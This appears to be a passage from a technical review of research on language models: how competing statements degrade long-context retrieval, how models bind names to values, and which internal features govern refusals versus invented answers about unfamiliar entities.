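The proofs don't show whether long texts cause trouble because of their length or because they contain more close competitors. Liu (2026) tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* with a simple retrieval task. Each text contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random position, and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu measured the probability the model gave the correct number.

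Every trial uses the same statement and question in four conditions:

- In the short condition, the text contains nothing else.
- In the neutral condition, filler surrounds the statement. The filler is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- In the competing condition, the filler consists of other statements in the same form, about things drawn at random from a list of 51 nouns.
- In the masked condition, the model can't attend to the filler, but the statement keeps its original distance from the question.

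Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, SmolLM2-1.7B, OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. All five received texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and some received texts of up to 32,768. The loss in each condition is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the correct number's probability in the short condition divided by its probability in that condition, so a loss of 0.69 means the probability has halved.

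On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 with neutral numbers, 1.20 with the same numbers masked, and 4.76 with competing statements. A loss of 4.76 means the probability fell to less than 1% of its original value. Accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 with neutral filler from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but was only 0.11 to 0.21 with competing statements. Three of the other models also handled neutral filler well up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo-2-1B was the exception, with a loss of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

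Because the competing statements use random nouns, some of them happen to give the river a different code. These rivals account for most of the loss. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.34 when there was no rival for the same noun, depending on the model, and between 1.38 and 3.24 when there was at least one. Accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without a rival and 0.25 to 0.52 with one or more. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the loss rose steadily with the number of rivals:

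| Rivals for the same noun | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |

If a text gives the river two codes and marks neither as correct, the question has no single right answer. An exact matcher would also find both codes, so these rivals do not show a weakness specific to graded matching, although a database that requires unique keys would report the conflict instead of choosing. A model that split its probability evenly between the two codes would have a loss of 0.69. A model that strongly favored one code and was wrong half the time would have a higher average loss, so the observed 1.37 could come largely from ambiguity.

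The other competing statements test graded matching better. An exact rule about the river would never match a statement about a lake, while an attention head gives it some weight. Liu found that such statements did little harm. In a separate test with up to five statements that shared only the form, their number explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss. Every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one competing statement about the same noun, so the experiment can't show whether hundreds of merely similar statements would do more harm.

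### Attention weight as a warning sign

Liu also measured how much attention each model paid to the correct statement. For each model setup, he chose the eight heads that gave that statement the most weight in the short condition. In every other condition, he then measured how much weight these heads gave the statement from the last token of the question.

Across 126,473 trials with texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model. The logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. On longer texts, from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the weight explained 32% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% on Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2% and 3%. The longest texts in each analysis were only four times as long as the shortest, which limited how much of the variation length could explain.

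Given the weight, the number of rivals for the same noun improved Liu's prediction very little, so the weight captures most of the rivals' effect. The weight was a much poorer predictor of small losses, and in texts without such rivals it explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

The failure was also abrupt. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed close to zero until the weight on the correct statement fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. The other models had different thresholds. Someone who watched only the model's answers would get little warning, because the weight can fall a long way before the answers get noticeably worse.

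Liu lists several limits. All the retrieval results come from one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. He measured the attention weight but never changed it, so the results don't prove that low weight causes the failures. He also measured it for only eight heads and a single token of the question, and other parts of the model may carry information about the statement.

### Does length alone hurt?

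Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. For math, coding and multiple-choice problems, they put the necessary information at the start and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. In separate runs, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word.

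With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B perfectly recited 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs. When the task was to add three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy fell 59% from a baseline of 96% within 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell only 8%.

Perfect recitation doesn't show that the models attended enough to the relevant text when solving the problems, because they recited and solved them in separate runs. A request to recite a passage may draw more attention to it than a question that depends on it. Du and colleagues therefore also masked all the filler, so that the model could attend only to the relevant text, and accuracy still fell.

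Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two models. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points, so the effect is real. But in his retrieval task, masking 32,000 tokens of filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left unmasked didn't lower it at all. Liu suggests that masking leaves a long gap in the positions, which was absent from the models' training. The damage from masking therefore can't be used to measure the damage from length.

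Du and colleagues had also tried blank space as filler, since it should distract the model as little as possible, but results varied between models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added numbers perfectly, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by 7.0 points, while Gemini's rose by 6.2. Blank space may be less neutral than it looks. In Liu's test on MMLU at about 4,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space.

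The two papers mostly measure different things. Liu tests whether a model can find a number, while Du and colleagues test whether it can solve a problem using information it can find. Liu's task required no reasoning, and neutral text did almost no harm to most of the models he tested. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning. He did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens, so it is still unknown how much of the loss at 30,000 tokens comes from length itself.

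Du and colleagues reduce the problem by asking the model to copy out the relevant information first and then answer from a new, shorter prompt. This raised GPT-4o's results on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, by up to 4%. The method removes the distance and most of the competitors at once, so it would help under either explanation, and the improvement doesn't distinguish between them.

### Would more attention help?

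Liu's results suggest that raising the attention weight on the correct statement might prevent failures. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention weights and found little benefit. They measured how attention declines with distance over 5 to 100 tokens, then added a fixed amount to the match scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, on the theory that these help a model carry information forward.

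With the largest increase, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. On ordinary encyclopedia text, this brought no significant improvement in GPT-2 or LLaMA-1B, and gains at short distances in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled losses at longer ones. LLaMA-3B got worse, although that result comes from only two runs.

This experiment doesn't contradict Liu. Dangal and Shakya raised the weight of common function words, while Liu measured the weight on the one statement that contains the answer. Dangal and Shakya also averaged attention over all heads, including the many that aren't involved in retrieval, and they did not test the altered models on retrieval.

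Dangal and Shakya tested retrieval in unaltered models, using one target fact and three similar facts about other names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first among the four in 84.0% of trials, and LLaMA-1B did so in 58.5%. Attention declined more steeply in LLaMA-1B, so its lower score is what the decline would predict, although Dangal and Shakya read the results as evidence that the decline doesn't predict retrieval. Their case is stronger within each model, because both models ranked the right name first more often at longer distances even as average attention fell. That comparison is still uncertain, because changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

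A direct test would be to raise the match score of the correct statement in Liu's eight heads, in texts where the model had failed, and check whether the model then gives the right number. One could also lower the score in texts where the model had succeeded, to see whether it then fails.

### Matching words and matching meanings

In Liu's task, the question repeats the wording of the statement, so the model can match identical tokens. NoLiMa, a benchmark that Modarressi and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which a long text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two sentences share no useful words, so the model has to connect the opera house with the city.

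*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that two open models did worse on NoLiMa as the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% of questions correct to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On another question-answering task in the same paper, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. The tasks differ in other ways, so the lack of shared words may not explain the whole gap.

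The margin formula offers one possible explanation. If "Dresden" matches "Semper Opera House" less strongly than it would match "Dresden", the right sentence has a smaller margin over its competitors and loses its weight in a shorter text. In the table above, an item with a margin of 3 does about as badly among 100 competitors as one with a margin of 5 among 1,000. Position also matters. The paper's method, which adjusts how the model encodes positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000.

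A model can also fail on NoLiMa because it hasn't learned where the opera house is, or succeed by guessing. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts the benchmark so that a model must cite the sentence behind its answer. Some of its texts also contain a second sentence that agrees with or contradicts common knowledge. This makes it easier to tell whether the model used the text.

Exact matching would do worse than either Qwen model on the Dresden question, because a database search for "Dresden" would return nothing unless someone had recorded the opera house's location. Graded matching can connect the two, but less reliably as the text gets longer.

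*Sense and Sensitivity* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar-sounding contrast for computer code. The researchers placed a function among 20 to 80 unrelated functions, in texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. The larger models could reproduce the function word for word over 95% of the time, wherever it appeared. Exact matching was enough because the researchers had labeled each line with a unique key to help the models find the function.

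The models did much worse when they had to predict the function's output. On functions made of simple additions and subtractions, median accuracy dropped by up to 92.73% relative to each model's best result as the function moved toward the middle. GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect with two-digit numbers but lost up to 31 percentage points with four-digit numbers.

The skill that Štorek and colleagues call "semantic recall" requires the model to work out what the code does after finding it. This is closer to the problem-solving that Du and colleagues tested than to finding something by its meaning. The code results therefore support the claim that long inputs can impair reasoning after retrieval, but they add little to the evidence from NoLiMa.

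None of these results comes from a frontier model released in 2026. Newer models may have larger margins or handle positions better, and could score much higher. However, Liu cites a 2025 report in which Hong and colleagues found that 18 frontier models performed worse on longer inputs, though the report did not fully separate the effect of length from that of content.

### Testing an item beside its rivals

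With exact matching, a developer can test whether a query matches a record and rely on the result after adding other records, but the same test can be misleading with softmax attention. An item that scores 5 higher than each competitor gets a weight of 0.94 in a test with 10 competitors and 0.13 in use with 1,000. Lengthening the test with unrelated text doesn't solve the problem. In Liu's experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B coped well with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler but often failed on texts of 2,000 tokens or less when even one statement conflicted with the right one.

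A useful test therefore has to include the most similar records the system will handle, such as old and new versions of the same policy or two customers with similar names. An ordinary program can search for records with the same key but different values before the model reads them. This catches conflicts in a fixed format but misses those that use different words.

Measuring attention can warn of a possible failure while the model's answer still looks fine. Suppose a developer finds that a model begins to fail when the weight on the correct passage drops below 0.35. If the weight is 0.70 in a test, adding one equally good match could lower it to about 0.41 (the denominator rises from 1 to 1.7), and adding a second could lower it to about 0.29. The developer would then expect the model to begin failing when the second match is added.

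This check requires access to the model's internal weights and a separate threshold for each model. It also requires knowing which passage is correct, so it suits tests with known answers better than live use. Even then it gives only a rough forecast, because attention left at least 42% of the variation in loss unexplained in every model Liu tested.

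## Variables and names: how language models keep track of what belongs to what

A model can find the right passage in a long text and still attach its contents to the wrong person. If the text says "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key", the model must associate the key with Bob to answer "What does Bob have?" Researchers call this binding. A logic program does it by substitution. Once `X` has the value `key`, it has that value everywhere in the rule, and changing Bob's name would make no difference. A transformer has no built-in variables, but training may produce a mechanism that serves the same purpose.

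### Labels that hold a pair together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for such a mechanism, mainly in LLaMA-30B, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters. Their texts described two people living in the capitals of different countries (for example, Alice in France's and Bob in Thailand's), but the same idea applies to the cup and the key. They proposed that the model adds the same label to the vectors of both members of a pair. `Ann` and `cup` would carry label 1, and `Bob` and `key` label 2. To work out what Bob has, the model would find the object with Bob's label.

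They tested this by patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a second text says "Carl has the map, Dina has the pen". They run the model on both texts, replace the activations at `cup` in the first text with those at `map` in the second, and ask about the first text. If the vector at `map` contains both the object and label 1, the model should answer that Ann has the map and Bob still has the key. The equivalent test with people and countries gave this result.

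In another test, they swapped the positions that the model encodes for `Ann` and `Bob`. The answers hardly changed, so the model was matching people with countries by something already in their vectors rather than by their positions.

If a label is a vector added to the vector for the content, averaging over many texts should isolate the difference between two labels. The objects vary across texts but the labels don't, so subtracting the first object's average vector from the second's leaves only that difference. Adding it to the vector for `cup` and subtracting it from the vector for `key` should swap their labels, and the model should then answer that Ann has the key. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference from 500 samples. The table gives the share of answers that still agreed with the original text. Guessing would score about 50%, because the measure includes only the two possible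 answers.

| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of labels reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

These labels work much like variables, in that they can be used with different names and countries, and often in different kinds of text. With three pairs, labels from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capital-city questions, compared with 88% for the questions' own labels and 31% for random vectors. Labels from biographies gave only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

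However, the model compares labels by degree. Unlike variables in a logic program, which are either the same or different, label vectors can be close together. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original labels in LLaMA-13B with mixtures of them. Many mixtures worked, but accuracy fell to about 50% when the two pairs had similar labels. The number of pairs a model can distinguish may therefore depend on how far apart it can place their labels.

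### Longer lists

Feng and Steinhardt used only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of two or three items on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Suppose the text is "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key, Carl has the map, Dina has the pen" and the question is what Dina has. They distinguish three ways to retrieve the answer:

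- By position, the model works out that Dina is in the fourth pair and retrieves that pair's object.
- By content, it looks for the object that goes with the name `Dina`.
- By pointer, it follows a direct reference to `pen` that an earlier layer has already retrieved.

The model needs the pointer to answer questions such as "Who has the pen?" In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at `Dina` can't record that a pen will follow, and a search for the person who goes with `pen` would find nothing. Instead, the vector at `pen`, which comes later, stores a pointer back to `Dina`.

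To separate the three, the researchers wrote a second text in which they lead to different answers. For example, it could say "Bob has the cup, Ann has the map, Carl has the key, Dina has the pen" and ask what Ann has. The researchers take the activations at the last token of this text, just before the model retrieves its answer, and insert them into the run on the original text. The model's new answer shows what the activations contained:

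| What the copied activations contain | New answer |
|---|---|
| The position "second pair" | key |
| The name `Ann` | cup |
| A pointer to `map` | map |
| None of these | pen, as before |

With 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Many other answers were objects from nearby groups, such as the ninth or eleventh when the copied position was the tenth.

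Matching by content or by pointer was more exact, because it raised the score of a single item and not its neighbors. Both could also fail to find a match. When the copied name didn't occur in the original text, the search by content contributed nothing, much as unification would fail. But the model still answered by falling back on position and choosing an item near the copied one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely more on content when the answer is the last item in its group, and more on pointers when it is the first. This also differs from a logic program, which answers "What does Bob have?" and "Who has the key?" from the same fact, `has(bob, key)`. In a task about objects in boxes, they blocked attention from the item named in the question to its earlier mention and the token after it. When the answer was the first item in its pair, accuracy fell from about 98% to 6%.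 When the answer was the second item, accuracy stayed at 90% even if the item named in the question couldn't attend to any item in the list. A developer who has tested only one form of the question therefore can't assume that the other will work equally well.

### Predicting the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's choice among 20 candidates with a formula. Each candidate *i* gets a score:

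score of *i* = (position weight × height at *i* of a bell curve around the copied position) + (content weight, if *i* is the item that content selects) + (pointer weight, if *i* is the item the pointer selects)

A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The bell curve represents the blur, and its width can vary along the list. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to results from Gemma-2-2B, then compared the predictions with held-out results. A score of 1 on their similarity measure means that two sets of probabilities are identical. The table averages over questions about the first, second and third item in a group.

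| Account of the model | Similarity to its actual probabilities |
|---|---|
| All three, with blurred position | 0.95 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Content and pointer only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every candidate | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Exact retrieval by position, the usual explanation before this work, did worse than giving every candidate the same probability. Exact matching describes retrieval by content and by pointer well, but retrieval by position needs a graded match.

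The researchers averaged the probabilities over 150 patched runs for each combination of position, content and pointer, so the 0.95 reflects how well the formula predicts typical behavior, not the share of individual answers it predicts. The formula may miss the effects of particular names. It also describes runs in which the researchers had made the three signals disagree. In an ordinary run, all three lead to the same item, which helps explain why the model usually answers correctly despite the blur.

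Adding filler sentences between the groups changed the mixture. The formula's general pattern held at first, but with 10,000 tokens of filler, content had less influence and the position signal had nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Liu found that neutral text did little harm when a model had to find one statement with no competing statements. When there are many similar pairs, neutral text may make them harder to tell apart.

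These results are compatible with those of Feng and Steinhardt. They changed the encoded positions only after the model had computed the labels, so the labels could still record the order of the pairs. They also used short lists, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position becomes less reliable in the middle of a list as the list gets longer.

### Following a chain of assignments

Keeping pairs together isn't enough if one variable's value is another variable. If Ann has the cup and Bob has whatever Ann has, a model must first find out what Ann has. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on problems of this kind. Each program contained 16 assignments and a final line asking for the value of one variable. A shorter example is:

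```
c = 2
e = c
a = 8
b = a
d = b
#d:
```

The answer is 8, which takes three steps to find (from `d` to `b`, from `b` to `a`, and from `a` to 8). The first two lines are distractors. The programs used the 26 letters as variables and single digits as values, and required up to four steps.

The model went through three stages in training. At first, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of a program. Much later, accuracy rose to 99%, and the finished model got more than 99.9% of 49,000 new programs right.

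To find out how the finished model did this, the researchers ran it on two copies of a program that differed only in the number at the start of the chain, so the second copy of the example would contain `a = 5`. They then copied the activations at one token in one layer from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 8 to 5, those activations carried the value.

Repeating this for many tokens and layers showed the value moving from the `8` to the `a` in `b = a`, then to the `b` in `d = b`, and finally to the question. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses an operation instead of learning a separate one for each.

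The model also represented names and values largely separately, whereas a substitution separates them completely. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions in the activations that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Patching only the number directions had the expected effect in 92% of cases, and patching only the name directions did so in 87%.

The shortcut never disappeared. When the answer is on the first line, the finished model often still copies it to the end of the question in an early layer, and patching the activations there changes the answer in over 80% of cases. When the first line is misleading, the chain-following mechanism overrides the shortcut. Someone who assumed the model always follows the chain would predict nearly every answer correctly but often give the wrong explanation. For some four-step chains, the researchers also lost track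 of the value partway through.

This model probably handles the letters alike because its training programs used them interchangeably. Training would never have adjusted the embedding of a 27th variable name, so there is no reason to expect the same accuracy with it. A logic program, by contrast, can use a new name immediately. The training data of large language models contains a huge number of names, but some appear far more often than others, so we have to test whether these models handle all names alike.

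### Changing the names

Renaming is a simple test because it requires no access to a model's activations. If Ann becomes Zoe throughout a math problem, the answer should not change. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models, including OpenAI's best at the time.

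Most models did worse on the variants. Gemma-2-9B fell from 87.0% to an average of 79.1%, and Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original problems may have been in some models' training data. They also hypothesized that the models were imitating solutions from their training instead of reasoning logically.

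Replacing one number with another changes the calculation, so it isn't renaming. The relevant comparison in *GSM-Symbolic* changes only names, such as those of people, places and foods. Scores then varied less between sets of variants, and were closer to the original score, than when numbers changed. Because the larger drops came from changing numbers, the paper's main results are weaker evidence about binding than they seem.

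Critics also questioned the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats the score on the 100 original problems as a fixed value. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued for a test that treats the originals and the variants as two samples. The difference matters because a score near 50% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 5 points. Mistral-7B got 48% of the originals and 41.1% of the variants right, a gap of 6.9 points that could easily be chance.

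Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school problem will solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so there should be almost no variation.

This reply better describes what exact binding guarantees, though it doesn't show that average accuracy falls. Suppose renaming causes a model to fail ten problems it had solved and to solve ten it had failed. Its average stays the same, even though the names affected twenty answers. The researchers set most models to choose the most probable token at every step, which removes deliberate randomness. Even so, Gemma-2-9B sometimes failed the renamed version of a problem it had originally solved, which a program with exact rules would never do.

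### Tests from 2026

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original open models. Their statistical method accounts for the fact that some problems are harder than others and that variants of the same problem are related. Only 8 of the models showed a significant change in accuracy, even without a correction for testing so many models.

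Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants tend to contain larger numbers than the originals. This difference accounted for half of the significant results that remained when they reworded the prompts. For five of the eight models, none of the four reworded prompts produced a significant change. They conclude that the affected models fail for different reasons, including fragile variable binding and weak arithmetic. But the variants change names and numbers together, so the study can't isolate the effect of names.

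A test of newer models looked at another part of *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues had added irrelevant remarks to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% on problems with such remarks.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in March 2026. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. On all 945 new problems, accuracy fell by a similar amount to the drop in the original study. But GPT-5.5 judged the remarks truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. It excluded, for example, a remark that an item had a different price last month. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from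 zero.

The result suggests that much of the drop came from remarks that a careful reader might also take into account. However, a sample of 117 is too small to rule out a drop of a few points. A second model that judged the remarks would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, although the drop on its selection was also indistinguishable from zero. Ignoring a remark about small kiwis is a different skill from handling a new name, so this test doesn't show whether current models pass the renaming test.

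A better renaming test would change only the names and count every answer that changes, as well as comparing average scores. It would still cover only a sample, because there are about 4 × 10²¹ ways to assign 23 names to 20 places in a list. With an exact program, an auditor can show that all the assignments are treated alike by checking that none of the program's rules mentions a particular name. The work of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggests concentrating the sample on the middle of long lists and asking each question in both directions.

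## When no stored fact matches: familiar names and invented answers

Every binding test gave the model a text that contained the answer. To answer questions about the wider world, a model has to rely on what training stored in its weights, which sometimes includes nothing relevant. Logic programs and language models respond very differently to a missing fact.

Suppose a Prolog database contains the fact `mother(mary_lee, tom)`, meaning that Mary Lee is Tom's mother. The query `mother(X, tom)` returns `mary_lee`, and the query `mother(mary_lee, X)` returns `tom`. Prolog can answer both queries from one fact because unification allows the variable in either position.

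For the query `mother(X, ann)`, Prolog tries every fact and rule, finds none that unifies, and reports failure, which it displays as "no" or "false". Under the closed-world assumption, which treats everything the program can't prove as false, this means that Ann has no mother. The assumption suits a train timetable, where an unlisted train doesn't run, but not a half-finished family tree. Prolog's rules can also use failure as a condition. For example, "not `mother(X, ann)`" holds while the search for Ann's mother fails, and stops holding when someone adds her to the database.

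Exact matching can therefore produce a false "no". But Prolog never returns Tom's mother when asked for Ann's, and a programmer can easily make it display "not in the database" instead of "no".

A language model has no built-in signal for a failed lookup. Its final softmax gives every token some probability, so "I don't know" has to score higher than the alternatives, like any other text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Claude continued with "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar to the model, but such sentences usually continue with a sport. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, Claude's response was an apology that it could find no record of an athlete with that name.

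### Declining by default

To find out why Claude declined, Lindsey and colleagues used a simplified copy of the model to trace which features raise or lower others on a given prompt. Then they changed those features in the real model. In their account, the conversation format itself activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress them. As an exact rule, this would be roughly:

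```
decline(Question) if about(Question, Name) and not known(Name)
```

The rule depends on whether the name is familiar, not on whether the model has the requested fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, Claude declined to name one.

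| Question | Normal response | Change to the features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Raise "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes an uncertain word, such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Raise "unknown name" | Still doesn't decline |
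| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Raise "known answer" | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by others | Lower "known answer" | Declines, if the change is large enough |

Four of the five results fit the account, but in the third row the "unknown name" features weren't enough to make Claude decline. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal values, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The evidence covers four names and one model. Across all the behaviors they studied, their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

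Graded matching explains only part of the Karpathy error. An exact program that used the rule above would also try to answer if its database contained Karpathy's employer but none of his papers. But its search for a paper would then fail, whereas Claude still had to produce some text.

### Steering recognition

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One feature responded mainly to known entities of all four types, and another to unknown ones.

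Recognition is graded but can still be quite precise. The known-entity feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then steered Gemma 2 2B by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activations. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

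Ferrando and colleagues also found that the attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity attend less to unfamiliar names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known entities, so the feature appears to affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer.

A later experiment found larger effects in both directions. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) steered Gemma-4-12B along the average difference between its activations for known and unfamiliar Polish athletes. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering toward "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and made-up athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies instead. Steering by the same amount in random directions never caused a refusal and often turned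 the output into nonsense. The test used only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka computed the steering direction from those same athletes.

### Does the model normally use these features?

Steering shows that a feature can change the model's behavior, but the model may not rely on that feature in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether Gemma 2 2B relies on the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in it. They first reproduced the steering result. With steering, the model declined to answer 79% of 400 questions about unknown entities, up from 33% without it.

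They then set the unknown-entity feature to a high but normal value at the last token of the name. Refusals rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting the feature to the value it reaches under steering, which is higher than any they observed without intervention, raised refusals by 12 percentage points. Steering itself had a larger effect, which may be because it also acts on the tokens after the name.

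In another test, they matched 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. The model declined to answer 27.7 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown question to the known one reproduced 12% of this difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Copying the same features' values in the opposite direction removed 7% and 20% of the difference, respectively. None of these effects was distinguishable from zero.

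Che and Li also compared common and rare names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. They then copied activations from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt. Copying all the activations in one layer at the name's last token recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered none. The activations at that token therefore carry the information the model needs, but this one feature doesn't.

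The information may be spread over many directions, or several components may carry copies of it. Che and Li found signs of copies in Llama-3.1-8B when they used the average difference between known and unknown entities instead of a single feature. Copying the value along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but removing it eliminated only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, copying reproduced 27% and removing eliminated 61%. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) provides further evidence against a single feature that both detects nonexistent entities and controls the response. It finds that the directions for detection and steering are close to perpendicular in three families of models, though most of its experiments use only 20 to 55 questions per condition.

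These results weaken the claim that the two published features explain ordinary refusals, but they don't show that graded matching makes refusals impossible to explain. Che and Li ran the same tests on 147 features that a small model uses to choose between "is" and "are". These features are also graded, but copying their normal values reproduced about 95% of the difference between singular and plural.

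The Karpathy case is somewhat stronger evidence than steering alone, because the "known answer" features were already active when Claude gave its false answer, and reducing their activity made it decline to answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism, altered it and mostly got the changes they expected, so they could give at least a partial explanation despite graded matching. They did not run Che and Li's tests on Claude, so it is still unknown how much of an ordinary refusal or invented answer depends on these features.

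### When an unfamiliar name doesn't lead to a refusal

Brzezinka also measured familiarity in twelve models from four families, using the names of 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 made-up ones. He trained a simple classifier on each model's activations from just before the model began to answer. In the largest model from each family, the classifier scored a real name higher than a made-up one 86% to 93% of the time. Scoring names by spelling patterns alone achieved up to 79%, so part of this result may come from how the names are spelled.

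In the Polish model Bielik-11B, the familiarity score also rose with an entity's Wikipedia page views. So did the share of correct answers, from 6% for the least viewed tenth of entities to 68% for the most viewed tenth. In Gemma-4-12B, the score separated real names from made-up ones but hardly changed with page views.

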